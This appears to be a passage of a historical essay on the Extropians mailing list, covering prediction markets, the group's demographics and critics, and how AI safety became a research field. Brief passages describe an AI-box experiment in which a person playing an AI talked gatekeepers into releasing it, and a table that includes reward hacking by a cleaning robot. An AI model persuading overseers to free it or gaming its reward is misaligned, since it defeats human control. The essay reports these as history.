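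Subscribers also knew one reason forecasts go wrong. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a post to extropy-chat in October 2005, passed on research by psychologists. It found that people who take the "outside" view, asking how often similar projects have succeeded, tend to be less overconfident than people who take the "inside" view and imagine in detail how a particular project will unfold. The extropians were very good at producing vivid scenarios, which can make unlikely outcomes feel likely.

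### Idea futures

Hanson's remedy was an idea futures market, in which people bet on claims. A share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim turns out true and nothing if it is false. Suppose shares in "a self-copying molecular machine by 2015" cost 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent expects to make 20 cents on each share, so they buy, which pushes up the price. Someone who thinks it is 10 per cent sells. The price settles at a kind of average of people's beliefs, weighted towards those willing to risk more money.

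This avoided the main fault of the Hawthorne Exchange, because a share in a claim has a definite value once the answer is known. Betting on events was not new, since Americans used to bet freely on elections, as Gwern points out in *Prediction Markets*. Hanson proposed using the prices to settle arguments about science and policy.

Hanson published the idea in academic journals, beginning with "Could Gambling Save Science?". "Decision Markets" (1999) extended it to choices. For example, people could bet on next year's unemployment if a law passes, and separately on unemployment if it fails. The organisers would cancel the bets whose condition was not met, and the difference between the two prices would show how traders expected the law to affect unemployment.

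Small markets have another problem, which is that a trader may find nobody to trade with. Hanson solved it with an automatic dealer that always offers a price. In the simplest version, a trader who moves the market's probability from p to r receives

b × ln(r / p)

if the claim is true, and

b × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p))

if it is false. Here b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses, and a negative result is a loss. If b is $100, a trader who moves the probability from 50 to 80 per cent wins about $47 if the claim is true and loses about $92 if it is false. Traders expect to make the most by moving the price to exactly what they believe. The sponsor pays for this information, but on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50 per cent it can't lose more than about $69.

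Hanson and three colleagues described a more ambitious design, the Policy Analysis Market, at a computing conference in 2003. The Pentagon-funded market would have let traders bet on combinations of political and economic events in the Middle East. That July two senators denounced it as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Hanson later studied the press coverage and argued that the better-informed articles had favoured the project.

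Prediction markets have since become a large business. By 2025 customers of two companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, were betting billions of dollars a month, much of it on sport. The markets work best on questions with a clear answer that arrives soon, and the extropians' favourite questions were seldom like that. Two honest people could disagree about whether a machine counted as an assembler, and nobody could collect on a bet that humans would go extinct. At 4 per cent interest, a share certain to pay a dollar in twenty years is worth only about 46 cents now, so its price would badly understate the probability unless the stakes also earned interest.

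## Who took part, who did not, and what did critics object to?

Prediction markets work best when the traders know different things, and the extropians were rather alike. In 1995 McClellan described them as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. The exceptions he met included Regina Pancake, who made props for science fiction films and had come to the group through cryonics after a car crash, and Romana Machado, who fixed bugs at Apple and modelled lingerie.

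The list attracted fewer inventors than its subject matter suggests. E. Shaun Russell, the institute's operations officer, told subscribers in *Re: Herding Extropycats* (2001) that most people developing the technologies were too busy to read and write to a mailing list.

### Counting the extropians

The institute's records are the best evidence of who joined, although they cover only people who paid. In February 2001 Russell found that 12.6 per cent of members were women. In *re: anybody out there?* (2001), Amara Graps, an astronomer in Heidelberg, explained why she had guessed 20 to 30 per cent. She had been to three Extro conferences and, like Russell, remembered that about a third of the people there were women. Chris Rasch, another subscriber, suspected that many of these women had come to indulge a partner's "eccentric interests", but Graps said that most had not. The proportion of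 women in the institute was close to that in her American physics courses, where about one in ten students had been women.

James Hughes, a sociologist who became one of the movement's main left-wing critics, cites a poll of the list from February and March 2002 in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). More than 80 per cent of the extropians polled were male, and more than half were under 30. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to bring in a wider range of people, but 90 per cent of respondents to its third survey were male, according to Jesse Reynolds's *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (2008).

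Most paying members lived in the United States. Russell went through the database in December 2001 and found 32 per cent in California, about 55 per cent elsewhere in the country, 5 per cent in Canada, 2.5 per cent in England and 1.8 per cent in Germany. The list was probably more international than this, since Russell knew of many extropians in Sweden and Australia who had never joined the institute.

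The evidence on race consists mostly of impressions. In 1998 a subscriber called den Otter wrote that everybody was under-represented except fairly young, white, well-educated, middle-class men. Hughes described the movement's origins in almost the same terms.

Political surveys show a clearer difference between the extropians and the later organisations. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) published two polls of members to answer complaints that the association was socialist. The last column comes from a 2012 survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the association.

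| Political position | Extropians list, 2002 | Association, 2003 | Association, 2005 | IEET, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 56% (with anarchists) | 23% | 22% | 27% |
| Liberal or progressive | Not given | 21% | 21% | 33% |
| Socialist or Marxist | Not given | 14% | 17% | 21% |

The categories don't match exactly. For example, Hughes counted "European liberals" as libertarians and left-wing anarchists as socialists. People also chose whether to answer, but differences in labelling can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 56 per cent and 23 per cent. Transhumanism could attract people with other politics, but few of them seem to have settled on the Extropians list.

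### Open to anyone

Anyone could join the list after the fee ended, but people usually heard about it through cryonics, science fiction, computing or libertarian politics. Max More knew that this limited the group. In July 1996 he told Hanson, who had surveyed subscribers' personality types, that he would rather broaden the appeal of extropian ideas than look for more people who already thought alike.

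Some women who joined also met hostility. Kathryn Aegis, a feminist and disability rights activist, described in *Re: Where are the Women?* (1998) what happened when she became the first woman to post to a separate Transhumanist list. At least fifteen men told her that they "didn't want girls in their sandbox", and two asked the list's owner to remove her. The owner, Sandberg and many other men defended her in a fight that lasted about two weeks. Over the next two years, women who had left that list or the Extropians list wrote to tell her why. Most mentioned misogyny, and some described crude advances or men treating them as stupid.

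Den Otter had offered a different explanation the day before. He thought women were more modest and less assertive than men, almost certainly for genetic reasons, and usually joined radical groups out of loyalty to a man. He had no evidence for this. Aegis had letters from women who had tried the lists and left. Her evidence is one person's account of private letters, but it explains why women who were interested enough to subscribe later left, which den Otter's theory can't.

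Political newcomers could have a similar experience. Goertzel says in *The Extropian Creed* that he once suggested to the list that compassion was a universal ethical principle. He got some abuse and a few refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, and then everyone returned to the earlier discussion. He remembers leaving when his free 30 days ran out, but he may have the details wrong, because he discovered the group through a book published in 1996 and Burch recalled that the fee had been dropped by the summer of 1995.

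In 2000 another subscriber wanted no further involvement with the institute because the list was so committed to free markets. More replied that the Principles "nowhere demand acceptance of specific economic or political systems". He was right about the text, but most subscribers were libertarians, and newcomers encountered them before reading the Principles.

The makeup of the list's membership affected some subjects more than others. Feynman's argument about stiff materials did not depend on his sex or politics. But the list had driven away some of the people needed to argue the other side about who would own the machines, or how people without savings would live once uploads had taken their jobs.

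### A cult?

The introduction printed above McClellan's article called the extropians a cult, but an editor may well have written it, and McClellan did not use the word in the article itself. Six days later the Ottawa Citizen ran a shorter version, *Up, up and away* (1995), without the word. McClellan teased the extropians about their T-shirts, their special handshake and their habit of calling death "de-animation", but he also pointed out that scientists in respectable laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

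Other writers also used the word "cult". In *Re: Extropian cult listing* (1997), a subscriber copied out the entry from *alt.culture*, a guide to popular culture, which described a "mini-cult of fewer than 500 members" with "slender achievements". A review in *The Nation*, quoted in *Resend of Extropianism in the media* (1996), put the extropians among the "cybercultists", along with body artists and builders of robot monsters. Not all the coverage was hostile. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, meant it kindly when it called the extropians "the ultimate in cockeyed optimists". After a long feature in *Wired* in 1994, More received over 400 emails, nearly all curious or enthusiastic.

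The organisers held a panel on avoiding dogma at the first Extro conference. When subscribers complained about the word in 1997, More asked whether the institute's spiral logo was giving people the wrong idea. Two years later he said he preferred a loose set of values to a creed that would exclude people. A later version of his principles, The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy*, includes the line "The world does not need another totalistic dogma".

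Some insiders discussed whether the group was a cult. In 1996 Yudkowsky told the list that he wanted to present the idea of the Singularity to outsiders, "not the cult phenomenon", as quoted in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*. In 2001 Goertzel, a critic of the group's politics, insisted that it was "just plain NOT a cult". A subscriber who posted as Zero Powers replied with a dictionary definition of the word and asked whether anyone could seriously say that none of it applied.

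"Cult" is the wrong word for a group whose members contradicted its founder in public and could leave by sending a one-line email. More also rewrote his doctrine when people criticised it, which cult leaders seldom do. But the special names and greetings made the group look closed, and a sceptical chemist or economist might reasonably have decided not to take part. The label is little evidence of whether the group's arguments were sound, but it may have kept away some of the critics the list needed.

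### People as information

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to the philosophy behind the technology. He called it "information positivism" in *Getting Deeper into the Topspin*, an unfinished web essay that expanded on his editorial for the music magazine SPIN. This philosophy treats everything that exists as information, so people can do to it whatever they can do to a computer file. If a mind is information, for example, a person can become immortal by backing it up.

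According to Lanier, people become extropians when they add Darwinian evolution to this view. If information systems can evolve without limit, nothing alive now matters as much as what the process will eventually produce. An economist who thinks this way may regard the economy as another evolving system, as deserving as a person or more so. Lanier thought this gave politicians such as Newt Gingrich, then a leading Republican, a new reason to let the poor suffer.

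His main argument was that "information doesn't exist". A Martian would see no important difference between a Macintosh and a toaster, because the patterns inside the Macintosh are letters or pictures only to people whose culture treats them that way. Anyone who describes a person as an information system therefore relies on cultural assumptions without noticing them.

The philosopher John Searle had made a similar argument in the early 1990s, holding that whether something is computing depends on how an observer interprets it. On a loose enough interpretation, even a wall is running a word processor. David Chalmers, another philosopher, replied that a machine runs a program only if its parts would also respond in the right way to other inputs. A Martian could test this by pressing keys, since the Macintosh would respond differently to each combination and the toaster would not.

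Chalmers's reply works well for computers, but it doesn't prove that a copied brain would be conscious or the same person. Lanier had found an assumption that the extropians' plans for uploading needed, and he deserved a proper answer. He was less fair about who held it, because his list of extropians and their sympathisers included Gingrich, the management writer Peter Drucker and the vaccine pioneer Jonas Salk. He was objecting to a mood in American technology more than to the few hundred people in More's institute.

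### Those who are left behind

In 1993 the cultural critic Mark Dery asked Hans Moravec what robots would mean for society and the economy. Moravec answered that this was largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that lives had always ended badly, and that in the long run only what was left over mattered. When Dery said he would not compare people at the bottom of society with failed reptiles, Moravec replied that he would.

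Dery used the interview in *Escape Velocity* (1996), his book on computer subcultures. Goertzel had taught the book at Rutgers University, and in *Re: Extropianism in the media* (1996) he told the list that Dery wanted future technology to have a social conscience. Two days later Lyle Burkhead asked whether subscribers should join a man who might set in motion the deaths of billions, assassinate him or do nothing.

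More told Burkhead to keep things in perspective, as Moravec was not planning to kill anybody. In Moravec's scenario, people would enjoy leisure while machines did the work, and those who wanted to could become posthuman. The rest might eventually be "consumed", or the posthumans might leave for space. More thought Moravec was "quite wrong about what's likely", and wanted to help more people upgrade themselves to make the nasty outcomes less probable.

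This answered Moravec's forecast, but Moravec's values troubled Dery more. Someone can accept that machines will replace humans and still think it would be terrible. Max More said that most extropians he knew cared about anyone who wanted to transcend human limits, but that offers little to people who don't want to or can't afford to.

Goertzel made a broader criticism in 2000. He accepted that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate, and that ending government might in theory be the best way to help the poor. But it bothered him that extropians wrote so little about how the benefits would reach everyone else. When McClellan raised this with More in 1995, More said the benefits would trickle down over the long run. Goertzel also described his friend Alexander Chislenko, a regular on the list who was unfailingly generous in real life but once said, only half joking, that people who couldn't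 pay for air should suffocate.

Critics have relied heavily on the Moravec interview. Dery conducted it, Goertzel quoted it, and Hughes took the quotation from Goertzel, so their three accounts amount to one piece of evidence. Critics could also have cited Yudkowsky's 1998 statement that he would side with the machines, or Hanson's forecast that uploads would earn subsistence wages, although Hanson did suggest a tax.

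The later transhumanists were not much more hopeful that humans and posthumans could live together. In the association's 2008 survey, only 46 per cent agreed that the two could share one society, a low figure for people who wanted posthumans to exist. Jesse Reynolds concluded that a majority expected serious conflict, but that doesn't quite follow, since some respondents may not have known.

### Hughes and the libertarians

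Hughes shared the extropians' hopes for technology but disagreed with their politics. He posted his essay, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, to the list in January 2002, after More and Natasha Vita-More had corrected some factual errors. He argued that people committed only to individual liberty would never build a large movement, because they had no good answer to public fears about whether new technologies would be safe and fairly shared.

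In 2001 Vita-More announced a Progress Action Coalition to fight opponents of biotechnology. Hughes thought this would create a practical problem for libertarians, because campaigning against bans on cloning or stem cell research would force them to face how much science depends on government support. He found an alternative in the ideas of FM-2030, an earlier figure in the movement, who had wanted world government, direct electronic democracy and an economy beyond both capitalism and socialism. The extropians who admired FM-2030 had mostly ignored these ideas.

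The association's first FAQ, which Bostrom wrote with help from Pearce, More, Aegis and Sandberg, partly supported Hughes's position. It said that if enhancements made society too unequal, governments could raise taxes and provide some of them free, including genetic enhancements "covered by social security", measures that do not appear in More's Principles.

Hughes's claims about risk were weaker. He claimed that extropians generally dismissed warnings of catastrophe because they expected the Singularity to come without collective action and save the clever. He called this a "techno-Rapture", after the Christian belief that God will lift believers to heaven. In the 2002 poll, the average respondent expected the next event that would reshape humanity's future to come in 2017, and only 21 per cent expected no such event.

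Yudkowsky objected within two hours, particularly to the phrase "millennial apocalyptic". The list's archive mostly supports him. Subscribers had spent weeks discussing gray goo in 1997, and by 2002 Yudkowsky had written a short book on making AI safe. Hughes reworded the passage in his March version but kept the accusation. Hughes's complaint about politics was better founded, because a group of libertarians was likely to examine the failures of governments more closely than those of markets.

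### Racism on the lists and the 1996 email

Hughes also forced transhumanists to decide what to do about racists who wanted to join them. In 2000 he revealed that a neo-Nazi site had joined a "webring", a set of transhumanist websites linked in a circle. The site quoted Hitler and called for a racist eugenics project using genetic engineering and selective breeding. Most members of the ring's email list abhorred this but disagreed about whether to expel the site. Some thought anyone who claimed to be a transhumanist had a right to be heard. The ring's owner closed the whole ring instead, and a new one banned racist sites. In February 2002 the association, with Bostrom as its chair, voted that doctrines of racial superiority were incompatible with transhumanism.

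Two decades later, a post that Bostrom had written as a 23-year-old student became an issue. In August 1996, a month after the Extropians list began its public archive, he had written to the list about the merits of blunt speech. As an example, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and said that he believed this. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought most listeners would hear the statement.

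Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, with an apology, after hearing someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He wrote that he "completely" repudiated the "disgusting" email, that it had not represented his views even then, and that he had apologised within a day of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care can cause differences in ability. He said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups and would leave that question to others.

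Many critics, including the philosopher Émile Torres, thought the worst part of Bostrom's apology was that he withdrew the slur without saying that his original claim was false. His defenders answered that nobody should have to give a verdict on a subject they haven't studied. That defence is weaker because Bostrom had already given a verdict in 1996, when he told a mailing list that a racist claim was true. He should tell readers plainly whether he still believes it.

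Oxford University, where Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. That August Bostrom posted an extract from the conclusion, in which the university said it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Neither his critics nor his defenders had much reason to be satisfied, because Oxford had condemned the views before it finished investigating and then left Bostrom to announce the result.

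The email helps to explain who was missing from the discussion, though it has no bearing on whether the Great Filter argument works or whether a superintelligence would share its makers' values. A black reader who came across the list that August would have found a subscriber using black people's supposed stupidity to make a point about style. The problem was known well before 2023, since in *The Specter of Eugenics* Abbott (2013) called on transhumanists to reject theories that trace social inequality to inherited intelligence.

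The membership also stayed narrow for a long time. Astrogator's Logs' *I Coulda Been a Messiah!*, by a former fellow of IEET, describes transhumanism as almost exclusively white American men. A friend replied that nobody had a policy of exclusion and that "primarily white boys think about this stuff". The same defence could have been made in the 1990s, but Aegis's letters show that people can be interested in a subject and still not want to discuss it where they are insulted.

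### The TESCREAL argument

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres, a former transhumanist, argue that ideas like these shaped the race to build human-level AI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism sees spreading minds through the universe as humanity's purpose, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

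Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism and related ideologies back to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Early eugenicists wanted to control who had children, and later ones hoped to improve people through genetic engineering. Gebru and Torres argue that today's enthusiasts have inherited the eugenicists' ranking of people by intelligence and their hope of perfecting the species. They also argue that believers in these ideas founded or funded several leading AI companies.

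Hughes, who had attacked the extropians from the left in 2002, defended the wider movement in 2023. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignored left-wing futurists. The association's polls support their objection, as more than a third of its members in 2005 were on the left. The acronym also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone building superintelligence, while More worries that they will delay it. Goertzel, the best-known modern cosmist, wrote that the extropians' alliance of technology and libertarianism "must be opposed with great vigor".

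An idea's origins cannot show that it is false. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, and their methods still work. Most transhumanists also want people to choose enhancements for themselves, which is very different from a state deciding who may have children. Critics can fairly answer that free choices may still produce a society that values some lives less, especially if everyone chooses the same traits. That objection does not depend on Huxley having been a eugenicist.

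Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything cannot be properly tested, because engineers normally test for safety by first specifying what a system is for. They recommend building AI for well-defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky, starting from the opposite position, reached a similar worry when he told the list that no one could think of every patch in advance.

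Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, combines both kinds of criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires took up the old hopes for space settlement, superintelligence and endless life because these hopes offer salvation and justify their businesses. That may explain why rich people like the ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. Becker is more persuasive when he goes through the obstacles one at a time, though his doubts about Mars have held up better than his doubts about AI. Mars has toxic soil, very little air and no magnetic field to shield settlers from radiation.

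## How did the talk become a research field?

Gebru and Torres blame the extropians' ideas for much of today's AI industry, while the list's admirers credit the same ideas for it. Both sides need to explain how a few hundred people arguing by email could have affected laboratories that now spend billions of dollars. Some of the links are easy to document, because former subscribers founded institutes, found donors and hired researchers. Others consist of little more than two people having once worked for the same company. The email discussions led to the field of AI safety, the study of how to stop AI systems from doing serious harm.

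### Two theories of how fields begin

One theory comes from a study of the phage group, scientists whose work on viruses that infect bacteria helped to create molecular biology. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, concluded that such fields grow in four stages. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, describes them roughly as follows:

1. A few researchers come to see a problem in the same new way. They may not know one another, and nobody is training students.
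2. They form a network, discussing their work regularly in twos and threes, and may eventually agree on a written programme.
3. A cluster forms at one or a few institutions, usually around three or more people with doctorates and their graduate students. Outsiders start to use a name for it.
4. The cluster becomes a specialty, with regular training and recognised jobs. Its students move elsewhere, and the sense of community fades.

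Most groups never become a research field. Mullins thought that to do so they needed an early research success, a good organiser, somewhere to train students, and money. Harvey objects that Mullins never looked at how some groups get the money and others don't.

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross compare scholars with political campaigners, and define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) quotes the four parts of their theory. Movements are more likely to start when high-status scholars are unhappy with the direction of their field. They are more likely to succeed if they can get jobs, money and prestige, have places to meet recruits regularly, and describe their ideas in terms that fit what people in the field already care about.

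Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that the theory is a list of helpful conditions, with little about how any of them works. If the later history of AI safety fits the theory well, that may be partly because people in the field had read it. Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the renamed Singularity Institute, and Frickel told him that the theory was "something like a recipe" for changing a field. Muehlhauser soon left to work for Open Philanthropy, which became AI safety's largest donor.

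### A more respectable transhumanism

By 1997 Bostrom was trying to separate transhumanism from Max More's version of it. He told the list that extropianism was roughly transhumanism plus anarcho-capitalism, the belief that markets can replace the state. More called this misleading because the Principles had never required libertarian politics. Bostrom apologised, but asked whether an extropian could believe that only a worldwide dictatorship would prevent a nanotechnological disaster.

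They also disagreed about religion. Max More expected Christian, Islamic and Mormon versions of transhumanism to appear as the ideas spread. Bostrom wanted to define transhumanism in a way that excluded them, because he needed a word for people who "think *like us*". More was right about the Mormons, who founded their own transhumanist association in 2006.

Early in 1998, Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom later said that it was for transhumanists of all political views, and that the founders also wanted a "more mature and academically respectable" movement, without the cultishness that critics complained of. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the association's FAQ. Its journal was first called the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

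The journal gave subscribers somewhere to publish work that established journals were unlikely to take, such as Sandberg's paper on planet-sized computers. Publishing there can't have done much for their reputations, because outsiders had little reason to trust transhumanists' reviews of one another. But in March 2002 the journal published one very influential paper, Bostrom's "Existential Risks".

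Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He called sudden disasters that kill everyone "bangs" and ranked them roughly by how likely he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Accidental gray goo was sixth.

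Bostrom's 2002 paper, which gave the field its main term, came out of extropian and nanotechnology circles. In the gray goo thread of 1997, he had worried more about attackers than accidents, and had said he would draw on the discussion for a paper on nanotechnology and strategy. In the 2002 paper's acknowledgements, he thanked Hanson, Robert Freitas and an audience at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He also thanked John Leslie, an academic philosopher who had reached the subject independently.

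In Mullins's terms, this was a network's written programme. It listed AI as only one of many dangers, so it was not yet a programme for AI safety.

### An institute for one problem

Yudkowsky wanted to start an organisation, and on 1 September 1999 he asked the list how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had begun. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked who had founded them, how many people they had started with, where they had found funders and volunteers, when they had become non-profits, and what their charters said. He was sure readers could guess why he was asking, but told them not to take it as a promise.

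Less than a year later, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins had made money from an internet company and paid for much of the early work. The founders incorporated the institute in Georgia and moved it to California in 2005, although *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) places it in California at its founding.

The 1999 post is good evidence that Yudkowsky looked to the two older institutes as models, but not good evidence of what he learned from them. The resulting organisation was quite different from the Extropy Institute. It had no magazine and no broad philosophy of life, and for several years its main activity was paying Yudkowsky to think about one problem.

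In 2000 he also started a new mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had invented for how strange a future someone could discuss calmly. Nanotechnology, uploading and human-level AI were at level three. Newcomers to the Extropians list had been told not to debate the basics, and on SL4 the basics in effect included most of what the extropians discussed.

In 2002 some SL4 subscribers were sure that they could keep a dangerous AI locked in a computer by refusing to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI in a typed conversation of at least two hours, and the first two people who accepted both released him. The second was David McFadzean, who had managed the Extropians list. Yudkowsky has never let anyone publish the conversations, so nobody else can judge his arguments. But the experiment did show that people who were confident they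 would refuse could be wrong.

The Singularity Institute fits Mullins's stages poorly. A cluster should have several people with doctorates who train graduate students, but Yudkowsky had never attended high school or university and had no students. The institute also lacked the early research success that Mullins thought necessary. It survived because a few donors thought the problem was important.

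### Oxford

Bostrom took the more conventional route. He finished his doctorate at the London School of Economics, taught at Yale and moved to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Its first funding came from James Martin, a writer on computing. Martin had given Oxford a large sum to study the problems of the coming century, and there is no sign that he got the idea from transhumanists.

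Some of the institute's staff came from the old forum. Sandberg joined in 2006, Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler later worked there for several years. A leading university would now pay someone to think about questions from the Extropians list, which had not been possible in 1996.

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, the year after the Oxford institute opened. The Extropy board said its mission was essentially complete, which was true if the mission was to get people talking about these subjects, but not if it was to help them become posthuman. The Extropy Institute's paid membership had peaked years earlier, and people who wanted to work on a particular problem could now do so elsewhere.

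New meeting places also replaced the mailing lists. In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky started the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which the Oxford institute sponsored. Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, *LessWrong*, in 2009. Readers who came for the essays on clear thinking would soon find others on dangerous AI. The Oxford institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose supporters were looking for the most useful way to spend their money or careers. This fits Frickel and Gross's account well, because the field now had several places where its members could keep meeting possible recruits.

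Oxford gave the work prestige, but the institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its statement, the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring or raising money from 2020. It did not close for lack of donors, since Open Philanthropy had promised it about £13 million in 2018. Mullins treats a university base as a sign that a group is becoming secure, but this field was growing quickly when one of its most important university bases closed.

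### Peter Thiel and the founders of DeepMind

In 2006 the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel helped Yudkowsky and Kurzweil start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the Singularity Institute. Thiel and his foundation gave the institute about $1.6 million over the following years, though he later turned against its pessimism. His funding is documented, but there is no good evidence that he had taken part in the Extropians list or got his views from it.

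The 14 speakers at the first Summit, at Stanford, included Drexler, Kurzweil, More, Yudkowsky and John Smart, who had all been on the programme of at least one Extro conference. Of the 20 speakers at the last Summit in 2012, only Hanson and Kurzweil are known to have been on one. The others included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman; Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The Summits probably introduced more outsiders to the subject than the Extro conferences had. But many speakers talked about other things, so speaking at a Summit is weak evidence of agreement with Yudkowsky.

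Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has said in interviews that they went partly to meet Thiel, whose investment fund became one of their first backers. Google bought the company in 2014. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

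This influence on who got money is documented, and it is awkward for the Singularity Institute, which wanted superintelligence built carefully or not at all. But it does not show that DeepMind's research came from the forum. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and this background explains the company's early work on games far better than anything on the Extropians list.

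Legg had closer connections. In the early 2000s he worked for Goertzel, and then at a2i2, a company run by Peter Voss, who had been a panellist at Extro 3. Axios, the blogger who traces modern technology back to the extropians, worked there with them while he was a director of the Extropy Institute. The account doesn't establish what Legg learned from whom, and Legg has credited a book by Kurzweil with getting him interested in human-level AI. The Singularity Institute's Canadian sister organisation also gave him a $10,000 prize for his academic work. In 2011 he named AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, so he shared the institute's worry, wherever he first came across it.

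### Making the problem respectable

Frickel and Gross expect movements to begin with complaints from high-status scholars, but in AI safety these scholars mostly arrived late. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel met in 2009, nine years after Yudkowsky founded his institute, and its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, the movement's central idea.

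This changed between 2014 and 2017. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author, began to argue publicly that AI researchers had to take the problem seriously. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 a landmark. Soon afterwards, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2017, several thousand AI researchers signed a set of principles drafted at Asilomar in California.

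The way researchers described the problem also changed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and then to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that turned their philosophical worries into tasks for machine-learning researchers. Its running example was a cleaning robot:

| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot |
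|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess, because its reward is for not seeing one |
| Scalable oversight | People are too busy to check everything it does |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It has learned to clean offices and behaves dangerously in a factory |

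Researchers could work on any of these problems without believing in a singularity. A student could run an experiment, publish it at an ordinary conference and get a job. This is close to what Frickel and Gross mean by describing ideas in terms that others already care about. But the problem of a robot with a wet mop is very different from Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that hides its goals, and solving the first might do little for the second. The paper's co-authors included Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive.

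*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) called AI safety "nascent" and noted that it had no independent conference, although the large AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. By Mullins's standard, the field was still somewhere between a cluster and a specialty over twenty years after Yudkowsky's post.

### Why nanotechnology and space went differently

Extropians had discussed all three subjects together, but different people took over each one.

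| | Nanotechnology | Space settlement | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Governments | Rich founders, investors and customers, including NASA | Private donors, then AI companies |
| Who took over | Chemists, physicists and materials scientists | Rocket companies | Machine-learning researchers |
| What happened to the early advocates | Mostly excluded | Mostly bystanders | Many stayed involved |

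Nanotechnology had by far the best start. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced its development from 1986 to 2005 using interviews, 52 Foresight newsletters, 327 newspaper stories and the records of twelve congressional hearings. Drexler spoke at one of those hearings, chaired by Al Gore, in 1992. Foresight's conference drew more than 500 people at its peak, and its keynote speakers in the 1990s included three past or future Nobel laureates: Smalley, Steven Chu and the chemist Fraser Stoddart. No transhumanist group then had anything like this standing with scientists or politicians.

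But Drexler could not control how others used the word he had made famous. In October 1987, a year after *Engines of Creation*, Britain's National Physical Laboratory was already offering money for "nanotechnology". It defined the word by size alone, as work between 0.1 and 100 nanometres, so a chemist could do it without believing in assemblers. The label was also useful for getting money. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that Congress was doubling the budget for medical research while physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about those fields.

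Scientists drew on the futurists' excitement when they asked for funds. Smalley, who later said that Drexler had got him interested in the field, promised Congress "a golden new era" in 1999. After President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, Drexler's warnings became a liability. Europeans had recently turned against genetically modified food, and scientists feared that talk of self-copying machines would turn the public against nanotechnology too. American and European public funding for nanotechnology rose tenfold between 2000 and 2005, but almost none of it went to Drexler's proposal.

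In 1998 Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute complained that "wannabes looking for funding" had picked up the word "nanotechnology", and she expected to have to keep inventing new terms. By 2005 the institute had adopted the much milder mission of ensuring that nanotechnology was beneficial.

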